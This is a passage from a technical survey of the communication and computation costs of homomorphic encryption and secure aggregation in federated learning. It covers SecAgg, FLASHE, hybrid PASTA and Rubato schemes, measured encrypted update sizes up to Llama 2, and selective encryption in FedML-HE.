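2. The server multiplies them by W, which is unencrypted, and packs the results into new ciphertexts.
3. The server shortens the modulus from 39 to 26 bits and sends the results back.
4. The client decrypts them, adds the contribution of its adapter and applies any non-linear function, then encrypts the input for the next matrix.

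The client decrypts after every matrix multiplication, so the server never has to do two multiplications in a row or bootstrap. The server also doesn't need CKKS slots, because it stores each column of weights in reverse order so that polynomial multiplication adds up the right products. With activations 3 and 5 and weights 4 and −2, it computes (3 + 5x)(−2 + 4x). The coefficient of x is 3 × 4 + 5 × (−2) = 2, the required sum.

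The server needs a key to pack the individual results into one ciphertext. This key contains at least one ciphertext for each of the 2,048 coefficients of the secret key, which comes to at least about 41 MB at 39 bits per ciphertext coefficient. The key would be the same size for a much larger language model.

An encrypted block takes up 9,992 bytes on the way to the server, 4.88 times its size at 8 bits per value. The result takes up 13,312 bytes, 4.33 times its size when only the 12 accurate bits of each value are counted. The adapters never leave the client, so traffic grows with the amount of training text and the size of the base model. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the client sends roughly 7 ciphertexts and receives roughly 13 per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). That comes to about 4 MB per token for all 16 layers, not counting the backward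 pass that computes the gradients.

On a laptop graphics processor (an NVIDIA RTX 4060), one encrypted training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds, or 216 seconds per token. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training over five steps, and the results matched closely. They also tested their rounding method without encryption for 2,500 steps, and the resulting model was almost as good as one trained with full precision. At the measured speed, 2,500 encrypted steps of 16 tokens would take 100 days.

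### Graphics processors and dedicated chips

Graphics processors suit encrypted training because they can work on many coefficients at once, but they are fastest with floating-point numbers, and lattice-based schemes need exact 32- or 64-bit integers. Frery and colleagues wrote their own multiplication routine, which performs about 800 billion integer operations per second, roughly a quarter of the speed of NVIDIA's floating-point library on the same processor. They expect that splitting the tokens among several servers would cut training time almost in proportion to the number of servers, so reaching one second per token would take 216 such processors.

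Dedicated hardware can run homomorphic encryption faster than a general-purpose processor, and one aggregation system, FedBit, uses a reprogrammable chip. But faster chips don't make ciphertexts smaller, so they don't shorten the upload. For the update with 6.74 billion parameters in CKKS slots, the transatlantic upload takes so much longer than encryption that even an infinitely fast chip would save less than a third of the total time.

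Encrypted fine-tuning would gain more from faster hardware. A processor a thousand times as fast would cut Frery and colleagues' 100 days of computation to about 2.4 hours, but sending the ciphertexts for the forward pass alone over the same transatlantic connection would take another 2.8 hours.

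## Using symmetric ciphers to keep uploads small, 2021 to 2026

Encrypted updates don't have to be larger than plain ones if the server only adds them. A client can hide a number by adding a random number to it and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. The result looks random and takes up no more space than any other number below the modulus. The server can add these results without decrypting them, but somebody then has to remove the random numbers from the sum.

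### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose three clients want to add the values 3, 5 and 7 modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 62 for clients 1 and 2, 17 for clients 1 and 3, and 45 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

| | Value | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | + 62 + 17 | 82 |
| Client 2 | 5 | − 62 + 45 | 88 |
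| Client 3 | 7 | − 17 − 45 | 45 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 215, or 15 modulo 100 |

The three uploads look random to the server, but their sum is correct. The modulus must be larger than any possible sum, so ten clients with 16-bit values need 20 bits per value. That is fewer than the 32 bits of an ordinary number, though the clients have to quantise their updates first, as they do with packed Paillier.

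A real update needs a separate mask for each of its P parameters, so each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed, and both expand it into P masks. With K clients, each one computes K − 1 masks per parameter, so computing time still grows with P even though the upload hardly grows.

The best-known protocol of this kind is SecAgg, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), it less than doubles the traffic and still works if a third of the devices drop out mid-round. But every pair of clients has to exchange keys, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten clients to 499,500 with a thousand. For this reason, the survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) considers SecAgg's overhead too high for very large systems.

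### Repairing the sum when a client drops out

If client 3 goes offline before uploading, the other two uploads add up to 170, or 70 modulo 100, instead of 8. The server has to subtract the masks that client 3 would have cancelled (70 − 17 − 45 = 8). To make this possible, each client splits its secret key into shares in advance and distributes them. In a three-client example from *LightSecAgg* (2021), any two of the three shares are enough to rebuild the key and then the missing masks.

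But client 3 may only have been slow. If its upload of 45 arrives after the repair, the server can add the masks 17 and 45 back to it and get 107, which is 7 modulo 100, the client's private value. To prevent this, SecAgg has each client add another mask that it generates alone, and split that mask's seed into shares as well. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes how the server then rebuilds the shared masks of clients that dropped out and the private masks of clients that stayed. The server must never get both kinds of mask for the same client.

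According to *LightSecAgg*, rebuilding masks is a major bottleneck when there are many clients. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server has to regenerate the mask that each of them shared with each of the 900 remaining clients. That makes 90,000 masks, each as long as the update.

Even when every repair succeeds, the server still learns the sum.

### FLASHE, 2021

In FLASHE, Jiang and colleagues leave a small part of the masks in the sum, which only the clients can remove. They argue that federated averaging needs neither a public key, since only the clients encrypt, nor encrypted multiplication. Their scheme works like this:

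1. *Key.* One client generates a secret key and shares it with the other clients. The server never receives it.
2. *Masks.* From this key, any client can compute a mask F(j) for any client number j. The mask also depends on the round and the parameter's position, so no mask occurs twice. FLASHE computes the masks with AES, the standard symmetric cipher, which many processors run in hardware.
3. *Encryption.* Client j adds F(j) to its value and subtracts F(j + 1).
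4. *Aggregation.* The server adds the uploads. Neighbouring masks cancel, which leaves F(1) − F(K + 1).
5. *Decryption.* Each client computes these two masks and removes them.

This example uses the values 3, 5 and 7 again, with masks F(1) to F(4) of 62, 17, 45 and 81. The first upload is 3 + 62 − 17 = 48. The second is 5 + 17 − 45 = −23, which is 77 modulo 100, and the third is 7 + 45 − 81 = −29, or 71. The server adds the uploads and gets 196, or 96. A client subtracts 62 − 81 = −19 from 96 and gets 115, or 15.

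The server doesn't have to repair the sum when a client is missing. Without client 2, the sum is 48 + 71 = 119, or 19 modulo 100, and the masks left in it add up to 62 − 17 + 45 − 81 = 9. The remaining clients can compute all four masks and subtract 9 from 19 to get 10, the sum of 3 and 7. This takes more computation than a full round because fewer masks cancel. With ten clients, each client computes 4 masks per parameter in a full round. If three are missing, each remaining client computes an average of 7.6.

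Jiang and colleagues tested FLASHE with ten clients on three continents and models of 0.27 to 1.2 million parameters. It added 0.5 to 5.3 per cent to the time per iteration and nothing to the traffic. Clients spent several seconds per iteration waiting for the server anyway, and used that time to compute the next round's masks. The table shows projected totals for the largest model, an image classifier:

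| | Training time | Traffic | Cloud bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 1.02 hours | 1.56 GB | $9.85 |
| FLASHE | 1.07 hours | 1.56 GB | $10.35 |
| Packed Paillier | 3.46 hours | 3.22 GB | $32.86 |
| BFV | 10.50 hours | 38.84 GB | $109.81 |
| CKKS | 16.13 hours | 56.70 GB | $167.59 |

In these tests, the two lattice-based schemes took up more space than they needed to. BFV used 64 bytes per value and CKKS about 106, whereas addition alone needs 16 to 32. FLASHE needs 2.5 bytes per value, so an update with 6.74 billion parameters would be 17 GB and take 18 minutes to send across the Atlantic at 15.6 MB per second. Packed Paillier would make the update twice as large.

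FLASHE also lets clients send only their largest gradients, which packed ciphertexts prevent. Each value has its own mask, so the server can line up the values by position before adding them. Sending the top 10 per cent of gradients cut uploads by a factor of five rather than ten, because clients also have to send the positions. Clients first shuffle the parameters into a secret order, so the positions reveal less to the server.

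FLASHE's main weakness is that clients share a key, which any one of them could give to the server. Paillier in FATE carries the same risk, so an organisation that already accepts it would not add to that risk by switching to FLASHE. FLASHE uses ordinary encrypted connections to the server to stop clients from intercepting and decrypting each other's uploads.

### Hybrid homomorphic encryption

A server can add FLASHE ciphertexts, but it can't multiply them. Hybrid homomorphic encryption keeps uploads small and still gives the server lattice ciphertexts. The client encrypts its update with a symmetric cipher and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. The server then runs the cipher's decryption under homomorphic encryption, which turns the update into a lattice ciphertext without revealing it.

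In a toy example modulo 17, the client's key is k = 4 and the cipher's mask is k² + 2k = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The client encrypts the value 3 as 3 + 7 = 10. The server has 10 and a homomorphic encryption of k. It multiplies the encrypted key by itself, adds the encrypted key twice and gets an encryption of 7. Subtracting this from 10 gives an encryption of 3.

The cipher needs to use few consecutive multiplications, because each one requires a longer modulus. AES is a poor choice because it works on bits. The server would have to do its later arithmetic on the encrypted update bit by bit too, which takes far more consecutive multiplications. *Pasta* (Dobraunig, Grassi and colleagues, 2023) presents a cipher designed for integer schemes such as BFV. Its three-round version, PASTA-3, starts from a key of 256 numbers, mixes them with public random matrices that change for every block, and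 squares or cubes the results. The first 128 numbers of the output mask 128 values. This takes only four consecutive multiplications of encrypted numbers.

Dobraunig and colleagues tested symmetric encryption of uploads on a small calculation similar to a three-layer neural network, repeated for 1,000 inputs of 200 numbers each. The client's upload fell from 7.4 GB to 1.5 MB, but the server's computing time rose from 17 hours to almost eight days, and its reply doubled in size. Much of the upload saving arose because each input of 200 numbers had previously taken up a whole lattice ciphertext with room for thousands.

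### PASTA and BFV in federated learning, March 2026

Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, combined PASTA with BFV to train a small image classifier with about 8,000 parameters on the MNIST digits. All clients had the same BFV secret key, so a client that intercepted another's upload could decrypt the PASTA key in it and use that key to decrypt the update.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) tests two remedies in the same system. In one, the client adds a random mask to its PASTA key before encrypting the key, and the server, which knows the mask, subtracts it without decrypting the key. In the other, the client encrypts the key, then encrypts the result with the server's RSA key. The test ran for ten rounds, with four of the twelve clients training in each round.

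| | Upload per client | Client time per round | Server conversion per client | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1.79 MB | 11.9 s | 1,451 s | 97.39% |
| Masked key | 1.79 MB | 12.0 s | 1,400 s | 98.35% |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 2.3 MB | 12.4 s | 1,432 s | 98.04% |
| RSA, 4,096 bits | 2.2 MB | 12.4 s | 1,440 s | 97.28% |

Both remedies protect the key without changing the weights, so the differences in accuracy are probably due to chance. Without encryption, the model reached about 99 per cent accuracy. In the RSA versions, the server also takes 12 to 19 seconds per client to decrypt the key, whereas removing a mask takes about a millisecond.

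In each round, clients spent 10.7 seconds training and a third of a second encrypting their weights. The server needed more than an hour and a half to convert four clients' updates, and then a fifth of a second to add them. Ten rounds take the server about 16 hours.

Nearly all of the 1.79 MB upload is the encrypted PASTA key, which takes up 1.83 million bytes (the table's megabytes are slightly larger than a million bytes). An unencrypted update would be about 32 KB. The clients send the key with every update. If the server kept it, later uploads would shrink to tens of kilobytes.

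Correia and colleagues report a 2,000-fold reduction in uploads compared with BFV alone, but their BFV version must have used many more ciphertexts than necessary. At N = 16,384, one BFV ciphertext can hold all 8,000 parameters and is about as large as the encrypted key. A version that only performs addition could use a single 256 KiB ciphertext from the earlier examples, which holds 8,192 values, so its upload would be a seventh of the hybrid system's.

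The server computes modulo 65,537, which limits the precision of the weights. The product of the weight range, the batches per client and the number of training clients has to stay below 65,537. With 8-bit weights, 63 batches and four clients, the product is 256 × 63 × 4 = 64,512, so adding a fifth client would exceed the limit.

### Server work grows with every block

Correia and colleagues found that conversion time grows linearly with the number of parameters, since the server has to evaluate the cipher once for every block of 128 values. 8,000 parameters make 63 blocks, each of which took about 22 seconds. At that rate, ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, would take 22 days per client in every round, and a model with 6.74 billion parameters would take 37 years.

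The blocks are independent of each other, so a server with many processors could convert them in parallel. Correia and colleagues also measured speeds 1.7 times as high on their own laptop. Parallel processing and the higher speed would both shorten the wait, but the number of blocks would stay the same.

*A Privacy-Centric Approach* (Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses Rubato, a faster cipher made for CKKS. Three clients trained a network with 25,408 parameters, also on MNIST.

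| | CKKS alone | Rubato and CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Upload per client | 16.8 MB | 1.05 MB |
| Download per client | 16.8 MB | 16.8 MB |
| Client: encrypting | 0.21 s | 0.56 s |
| Server, per client | 0.004 s | 39.8 s |

A client can do almost all of its 0.56 seconds of encryption work before its update is ready, and the server can do 33 of its 40 seconds of work in advance. Conversion takes about 1.6 milliseconds per parameter, roughly a hundredth of the time PASTA took, though on a faster machine. At that rate, converting 6.74 billion parameters would still take four months per client.

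The server needs 11.27 GB of rotation keys, and the encrypted symmetric key takes up another 738.5 MB. Neither grows with the model, so they matter less for larger models, but here they are more than 10,000 times as large as an upload.

*Presto* (2025), a design for running Rubato and a related cipher on a reprogrammable chip, raises throughput sixfold and cuts energy use by a factor of 47 to 75. This could help a battery-powered client, but the client's encryption was already the smallest part of the work, and dedicated client hardware doesn't reduce the server's work.

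### The sum is still a lattice ciphertext

Hybrid encryption makes only the upload smaller. The server still returns the sum in the same form as without the symmetric cipher, so Nguyen and colleagues cut a client's total traffic by only about half, from 33.6 to 17.8 MB per round.

The download is this large partly because the conversion requires evaluating the cipher, which takes many multiplications and therefore needs a large ring and a long modulus. CKKS used only for addition can work with N = 8,192 and two machine words per coefficient. The network's parameters would then fill seven ciphertexts, or 1.8 MB in each direction, and the total of 3.7 MB would be about a fifth of the hybrid system's traffic. The hybrid system could close part of this gap if its server shortened the modulus before sending the sum, as Frery and colleagues' server does.

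Empty slots add to the overhead. Nguyen and colleagues encrypt each layer separately, so the second layer, with 320 parameters, takes up as much space as the first, with 25,088. In the PASTA system, each block of 128 values becomes its own BFV ciphertext, which has room for 16,384. A model of 8,000 parameters therefore needs 63 ciphertexts. If the server returned them all, each the size of the encrypted key, every client would download about 115 MB.

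### Does the expansion factor approach 1?

*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* claims that with the Damgård–Jurik scheme, a generalisation of Paillier, the expansion factor of an encrypted update approaches 1 as the model grows. The scheme's plaintexts are numbers modulo n^j and its ciphertexts are numbers modulo n^(j+1), for any positive whole number j, so a ciphertext is about (j+1)/j times as long as its plaintext. This factor is 2 for Paillier, where j = 1, and falls to 1.1 for j = 10 and 1.01 for j = 100.

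The client packs the whole update into one long number and chooses j so that it fits. For P values of b bits each, the ciphertext has

(⌈P × b / log n⌉ + 1) × log n bits

With a 2,048-bit n and 3 bytes per value, this gives:

| Parameters | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 bytes | 768 bytes | 2.56 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 bytes | 30,464 bytes | 1.015 |
| 1 million | 3.0 MB | 3.0 MB | 1.0001 |
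| 6.74 billion | 20.2 GB | 20.2 GB | 1.0000 |

The formula is correct, and encryption never adds more than 512 bytes. The factor approaches 1 because this overhead stays the same while the update grows. But the upload still grows by 3 bytes per parameter, and sending 20.2 GB across the Atlantic takes almost 22 minutes. The factor is also measured against fixed-length integers, which already include room for the sum.

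Computation is the larger obstacle. For a million parameters, the client would have to calculate with numbers of 24 million bits. A longer plaintext requires more multiplications of longer numbers, so the time for direct encryption grows at least with the square of P. To keep the time linear in P, the client has to split the update into ciphertexts of a fixed length, but then the factor stops falling. With j = 10, for example, it stays at 1.1, and each value takes at least five times as much computation as with packed Paillier.

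*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* also proposes a hybrid method for ordinary Paillier but does not benchmark it. The client encrypts a random key k with Paillier and masks its i-th value with k × a_i modulo a prime, where a_i is a public number. The server can use the encrypted key to compute an encryption of each mask and then remove the mask. Uploads again approach the size of the plain update, but the server then holds one 512-byte ciphertext per parameter.

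The method is also insecure, despite a proof in the paper. Each mask looks random on its own, but all of them are known multiples of the same key. If the prime is 101, the key k is 37 and the first multiplier a₁ is 5, the first mask is 185, or 84 modulo 101. A client whose first value is 0 sends −84, or 17. Anyone who sees the 17 and guesses that the value was 0 can recover the mask, 84, divide it by 5 modulo 101 to get the key, and then unmask the rest of the update.

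## Measured costs from a hundred to seven billion parameters, from 2023

If clients fill their ciphertexts, the formula ⌈P / s⌉ × c predicts that upload size grows linearly with the number of parameters. In 2023, Jin and colleagues measured upload sizes for 14 models, from a linear model with 101 parameters to the language model Llama 2 with 6.74 billion, and the results fit the formula closely. Two studies from 2026 report far higher overhead per parameter for very small models, mainly because the ciphertexts were almost empty.

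### Fourteen models, one set-up

Jin and colleagues used CKKS with 4,096 values per ciphertext, 128-bit security and parameters that allow one multiplication. They tested with three clients on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. The times in the table are for aggregating the three clients' models and exclude local training and data transfer. The ciphertext counts are P divided by 4,096, rounded up.

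| Model | Parameters | Ciphertexts | Encrypted size | Expansion factor | Time, encrypted | Time, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 101 | 1 | 266 KB | 241 | 0.2 s | 0.001 s |
| Small network (MLP) | 79,510 | 20 | 5.20 MB | 17.1 | 0.6 s | 0.01 s |
| ResNet-18 | 12.6 million | 3,066 | 797 MB | 16.6 | 20 s | 1.1 s |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 6,240 | 1.58 GB | 16.6 | 47 s | 5.4 s |
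| BERT | 109 million | 26,730 | 6.78 GB | 16.6 | 137 s | 20 s |
| Llama 2 | 6.74 billion | 1,645,508 | 417 GB | 30.9 | 13,067 s | 2,424 s |

At 266 KB each, 1,645,508 ciphertexts come to 417.43 GB, the size Jin and colleagues give for Llama 2. Their units are powers of 1,024, so this is 448 billion bytes. The estimate of 64 bytes per parameter gives a lower figure, 431 billion, because each stored ciphertext is about 4 per cent larger than its coefficients alone.

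The expansion factor stays close to 16.6 for models from under a million to 109 million parameters. The linear model and Llama 2 are consistent with the formula, although they seem to break this pattern.

The linear model fills only 101 of the 4,096 places in its one ciphertext. The factor of 241 understates the expansion because the unencrypted file takes up 1.10 KB, while 101 numbers of 32 bits need only 404 bytes. For the numbers alone, the factor is 674. Extra data in the unencrypted file also makes the expansion look unusually small for a small forecasting model with 5,609 parameters. Its file is more than twice as large as its parameters, and without the extra data the factor would be 24 instead of 10.

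*Llama 2* has a higher factor because its unencrypted parameters take up 16 bits each instead of 32, while its ciphertexts are the same size as BERT's and carry as many values. Halving the size of the unencrypted parameters should double the factor to 33.2. The paper gives 30.9 because it measures the unencrypted model (13.5 GB) in decimal gigabytes and the encrypted one in units based on powers of 1,024.

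### Computing time is less regular

Aggregating Llama 2 under encryption took 95 times as long as aggregating BERT, although Llama 2 has only 62 times as many parameters. Without encryption, the ratio was 123, so encryption can't fully explain why the time grew faster than the parameter count. Memory is a likely cause, because the test machine had only 32 GB, and three copies of Llama 2 take up 40 GB unencrypted and 1.3 TB encrypted.

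BERT took 1.25 microseconds per parameter, compared with 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.9 for Llama 2, so the jump to Llama 2 is much smaller from ResNet-50 than from BERT. The forecasting model took 2.8 seconds, longer than an image model with 300 times as many parameters, and it was slow without encryption too. Something other than the number of parameters affects these times, perhaps the number of separate layers the software has to take apart and reassemble.

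Setting up the encryption takes most of the time for the smallest models, so the linear model took about 150 times as long with encryption as without, while the largest models took only 4 to 9 times as long.

### Leaving places empty

Jin and colleagues then varied the number of values per ciphertext for an image model with 1,663,370 parameters:

| Values per ciphertext | Ciphertexts | Size of one update | Time |
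|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,625 | 407 MB | 7.8 s |
| 2,048 | 813 | 205 MB | 3.7 s |
| 4,096 | 407 | 103 MB | 1.9 s |

Each ciphertext takes up 257 to 260 KB in all three cases, whether it is full or three-quarters empty. A client that fills only a quarter of the slots therefore needs to send about four times as much data and use about four times as much computing time.

The researchers also varied the scale, which sets the precision, from 14 to 52 bits. This didn't change the size and barely changed the time. At 33 bits and above, the encrypted model was as accurate as the unencrypted one. At 14 and 20 bits, its accuracy differed from the unencrypted model's by −1.85 to +0.32 percentage points. A scale of 14 bits could therefore reduce accuracy without reducing traffic, at least in software that doesn't shorten the stored coefficients to match.

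### More clients and slower connections

In a test of the same image model with up to 200 clients, the server did most of the extra work. With 200 clients, the server would receive about 21 GB per round for a model that is 6 MB unencrypted. If the server is overloaded, Jin and colleagues' system can leave some clients out of a round, which they say has little effect on the model.

For the bandwidth tests, they trained a fully encrypted ResNet-50 over the three connections described earlier. The next table gives the time to upload one update at each speed, calculated from the sizes above, and adds Llama 2 for comparison.

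| Connection | ResNet-50, unencrypted | ResNet-50, encrypted | Llama 2, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a data centre (5 GB per second) | 0.02 s | 0.3 s | 90 s |
| Within a region (592 MB per second) | 0.2 s | 2.9 s | 13 minutes |
| Across the Atlantic (15.6 MB per second) | 6.6 s | 109 s | 8 hours |

Encrypted aggregation of ResNet-50 takes 47 seconds of computing. That is far longer than the upload on either of the faster connections, but less than half as long as the transatlantic upload. For Llama 2, computing takes 3.6 hours, which is also shorter than the transatlantic upload but longer than an upload within a region. A faster processor would therefore help organisations in the same region much more than partners on different continents.

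### Running out of memory

The size of an encrypted update also depends on the software. For the image model with 1.66 million parameters, it was 87 MB (55 bytes per parameter) in IBM's federated learning framework, 106 MB (67 bytes) in Jin and colleagues' system and 130 MB (82 bytes) in NVIDIA FLARE. The packing test lists 103 MB for Jin and colleagues' system, but 407 ciphertexts of 266 KB make 106 MB. Jin and colleagues attribute IBM's lower figure to efficient packing.

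FLARE didn't complete its run with BERT on the 32 GB machine. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the larger files produced by TenSEAL, the encryption library that FLARE uses. At 82 bytes per parameter, one encrypted copy of BERT takes up 8.3 GB. If the server holds three clients' updates and their sum at once, it needs about 33 GB. Jin and colleagues' own system needs about 27 GB for the same four copies.

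A server can avoid holding all the encrypted updates at once by adding each one to a running total as it arrives, or by processing the model in sections, since no ciphertext depends on any other.

### Two thousand parameters in 250 MiB

Böhm, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning*, measured a much higher overhead. They trained six small models to recognise brain tumours in MRI scans, usually with 20 clients. Four of the models included quantum layers, which the researchers simulated on ordinary processors. One of the others, a conventional image model with 2,068 parameters, takes up about 9 KiB unencrypted. With CKKS, each client received 259 MiB from the server and sent back 659 MiB in every round.

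This model has no quantum layers, so they can't be the reason. Böhm and colleagues point to their encryption settings, which they left at TenSEAL's defaults, and to encrypting each layer separately. Neither is enough to explain the size.

Keys account for little or none of the traffic. They would add the same amount to every model's traffic, whatever its size, but traffic in all six models is proportional to the number of parameters, at 0.125 MiB per parameter for downloads and 0.319 MiB for uploads.

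The default settings are N = 8,192 and a modulus with four primes, one of which is used only for evaluation keys. They allow more multiplications than Jin and colleagues' settings, but make a ciphertext only about a quarter larger.

Böhm and colleagues' clients uploaded 0.319 MiB (326 KiB) per parameter. Jin and colleagues' TenSEAL ciphertexts were also 326 KiB, but each carried up to 4,096 parameters. Böhm and colleagues' clients therefore appear to have sent a complete ciphertext for every parameter.

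Downloads are smaller, probably because the server rescales the ciphertexts while averaging, which shortens the modulus. A downloaded ciphertext is 128 KiB, which is enough for two polynomials with one machine word per coefficient.

The table shows how much the layout matters. It keeps the 326 KiB ciphertext and changes only the number of values in each.

| Layout for 2,068 parameters | Ciphertexts | Upload per client |
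|---|---|---|
| One parameter per ciphertext | 2,068 | 659 MiB |
| Weights and biases of each layer separately | 8 | 2.6 MiB |
| All parameters in one list | 1 | 0.32 MiB |

The sparse layout also explains the memory problems. Clients needed about 4 GiB instead of 1 GiB, and the server's memory use rose from less than 1 GiB to more than 50 GiB. Böhm and colleagues had planned to use larger models, but one with 12.85 million parameters ran out of memory on the client side, even with 200 GB available. Its update would take up 4.3 TB with one parameter per ciphertext, compared with about 1 GB in full ciphertexts.

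Training time increased much less. The conventional model took 240 minutes to train with encryption and 205 without. A client encrypted its parameters in 1.7 seconds. The server took 58 seconds per round to combine the encrypted updates, compared with 0.03 seconds without encryption. All the clients ran on one computer, so these times exclude the time needed to send hundreds of megabytes over a network.

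Böhm and colleagues conclude that the overhead makes encryption largely impractical and forces a choice between privacy and model complexity. Their measurements support this only for nearly empty ciphertexts. With full packing, the upload for a model with 4,096 parameters would be no larger than for one with 2,068, and the model that exceeded the available memory would fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.

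### Eleven and sixty-six parameters in Swedish health data

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models to predict heart attacks and heart failure. They divided the records of 660,427 people among four clients, one for each of four Swedish counties. Two clients ran on rented cloud machines with only 4 GB of memory and communicated with the server over the public internet. The researchers used NVIDIA FLARE with CKKS and N = 8,192.

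| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 | 66 |
| Encrypted update, as reported | 1.8 KB | 5.4 MB |
| Encryption | 0.005 s | 0.013 s |
| Decryption | 0.005 s | 0.007 s |
| 250 rounds, unencrypted | 1,181 s | 37,771 s |
| 250 rounds, encrypted | 1,117 s | 63,713 s |

The 1.8 KB is almost certainly a mistake, because a single ciphertext takes up 205 to 262 KB at these settings, depending on how compactly the software stores it. If the correct figure is 1.8 MB, both reported sizes make sense as totals for four clients, with one ciphertext per parameter group from each client. Logistic regression has two groups, the coefficients and the intercept, which makes 8 ciphertexts. The neural network has six, the weights and biases of three layers, which makes 24. Each ciphertext would then be 225 KB in both cases.

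The update probably grew from kilobytes to megabytes because the network has more layers. Either model's parameters, 11 or 66, fit easily into one ciphertext, so a client that put them all into one list would upload the same amount for both models. Sharma and colleagues instead take the growth as a sign that encryption suits smaller models better.

Encryption also can't account for the seven extra hours that the neural network took. Encrypting and decrypting 250 times takes a total of five seconds per client. Sending 5.4 MB each way in every round would take about 45 minutes in total, even at 1 MB per second. Sharma and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which hides individual records by adding random noise to the updates. That version sends no ciphertexts, yet it took 17.4 hours, compared with 17.7 hours with encryption. Some other difference between the runs must have caused most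 of the delay.

Encryption didn't make the predictions worse. The neural network scored 0.686 with encryption and 0.680 without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differential privacy lowered the neural network's score to 0.657 and logistic regression's from 0.663 to 0.623. Sharma and colleagues therefore considered homomorphic encryption more practical for their task.

### Above a billion parameters

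The Llama 2 test from 2023 still appears to be the largest published measurement of a fully encrypted update. Researchers have since worked with other models above a billion parameters, but they usually encrypt only a small part of what the clients train. (The encrypted fine-tuning by Frery and colleagues used a billion-parameter model, but it encrypts activations and not updates.)

In *SHE-LoRA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They compared CKKS with a Paillier-based method that encrypts the same share of the adapter parameters. The results below are for five rounds with 10 per cent of those parameters encrypted.

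| | CKKS | Paillier |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | 1,868 MB | 5,323 MB |
| Encryption time | 262 s | 15,375 s |

The encrypted part is a tiny fraction of the model. If the Paillier keys had 2,048 bits and each ciphertext held one value, 5,323 MB would be about 10 million ciphertexts, or 2 million per round, which is less than a thousandth of the number of model parameters. The time works out at 1.5 milliseconds per ciphertext, which supports this estimate because it is close to the 1.25 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues measured in FATE.

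On the same assumption, CKKS used about 180 bytes per value, nearly three times as many as full ciphertexts need at these settings. Liu and colleagues encrypt the selected columns of each matrix in blocks, which probably leaves many ciphertext slots empty. Even so, CKKS was 59 times as fast as Paillier and produced about a third as much data.

*DictPFL* (Xue, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes tests on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The paper reports that its method, which trains and sends far fewer values, cuts traffic by a factor of 402 to 748 across the models tested, compared with encrypting every gradient.

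Full encryption makes updates especially large at their settings. They used N = 65,536 and a 1,555-bit modulus, enough for 12 consecutive multiplications, although aggregation needs one at most. The formula of 4 log Q bits per parameter gives 778 bytes, about 12 times as much as in Jin and colleagues' tests. A fully encrypted TinyLlama update would take up roughly 855 GB, almost twice as much as the encrypted Llama 2, which has six times as many parameters.

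## Encrypting only part of the model, 2023 to 2026

CKKS uses about 64 bytes for a number that takes 2 or 4 bytes unencrypted, so a client can send much less data by encrypting fewer numbers. With selective encryption, clients encrypt only the parameters that would reveal most about their data and send the rest unencrypted. Jin and colleagues built their 2023 system, FedML-HE, around this idea.

### How FedML-HE chooses what to encrypt

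The clients agree on a common list of positions, called a mask, before training starts:

1. *Scoring.* Each client scores every parameter by how strongly its gradient responds to a change in the data.
2. *Combining.* The client encrypts all its scores and sends them to the server, which adds up everyone's scores, giving more weight to clients with more data.
3. *Selecting.* The fraction p of parameters with the highest combined scores becomes the mask.
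4. *Training.* In every round, clients encrypt the parameters in the mask. The server adds encrypted values to encrypted values and plain values to plain ones.

For a parameter w and a client with M examples, the score is

(1/M) × Σ | ∂/∂y_k (∂ℓ / ∂w) |

where ℓ is the training loss and y_k is the correct answer for example k. The inner derivative is the gradient, and the outer one gives its change when the answer changes.

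Suppose one client scores four parameters 8, 1, 5 and 2, and another scores them 2, 1, 9 and 4. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 2, 14 and 6. If p is 50 per cent, both clients encrypt the first and third parameters, although the second client would have picked the third and fourth based on its own scores.

In Jin and colleagues' algorithm, the server makes the selection under encryption. CKKS has no direct way to compare encrypted numbers, so it would be simpler for the clients to decrypt the totals and sort them. Either way, each client must first upload one encrypted score per parameter, which takes as much space as a fully encrypted update.

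### What a partly encrypted update costs

If an encrypted parameter takes up c / s bytes and a plain one b bytes, each client uploads about

p × P × (c / s) + (1 − p) × P × b bytes

per round. Jin and colleagues tested this on a Vision Transformer, an image model with 86.4 million parameters, with three clients:

| Share encrypted | Size of one update | Relative to unencrypted | Aggregation time |
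|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 330 MB | 1.0 | 17.7 s |
| 10% | 844 MB | 2.6 | 30.9 s |
| 30% | 1.83 GB | 5.7 | 50.3 s |
| 50% | 2.83 GB | 8.8 | 70.2 s |
| 70% | 3.84 GB | 11.9 | 88.9 s |
| 100% | 5.35 GB | 16.6 | 112.5 s |

The sizes match the formula almost exactly. At 10 per cent, the encrypted part takes up 548 MB and the plain part 297 MB. Partial encryption takes four or five seconds longer than a straight line between the first and last rows would give, perhaps because the software has to split each model and put it back together.

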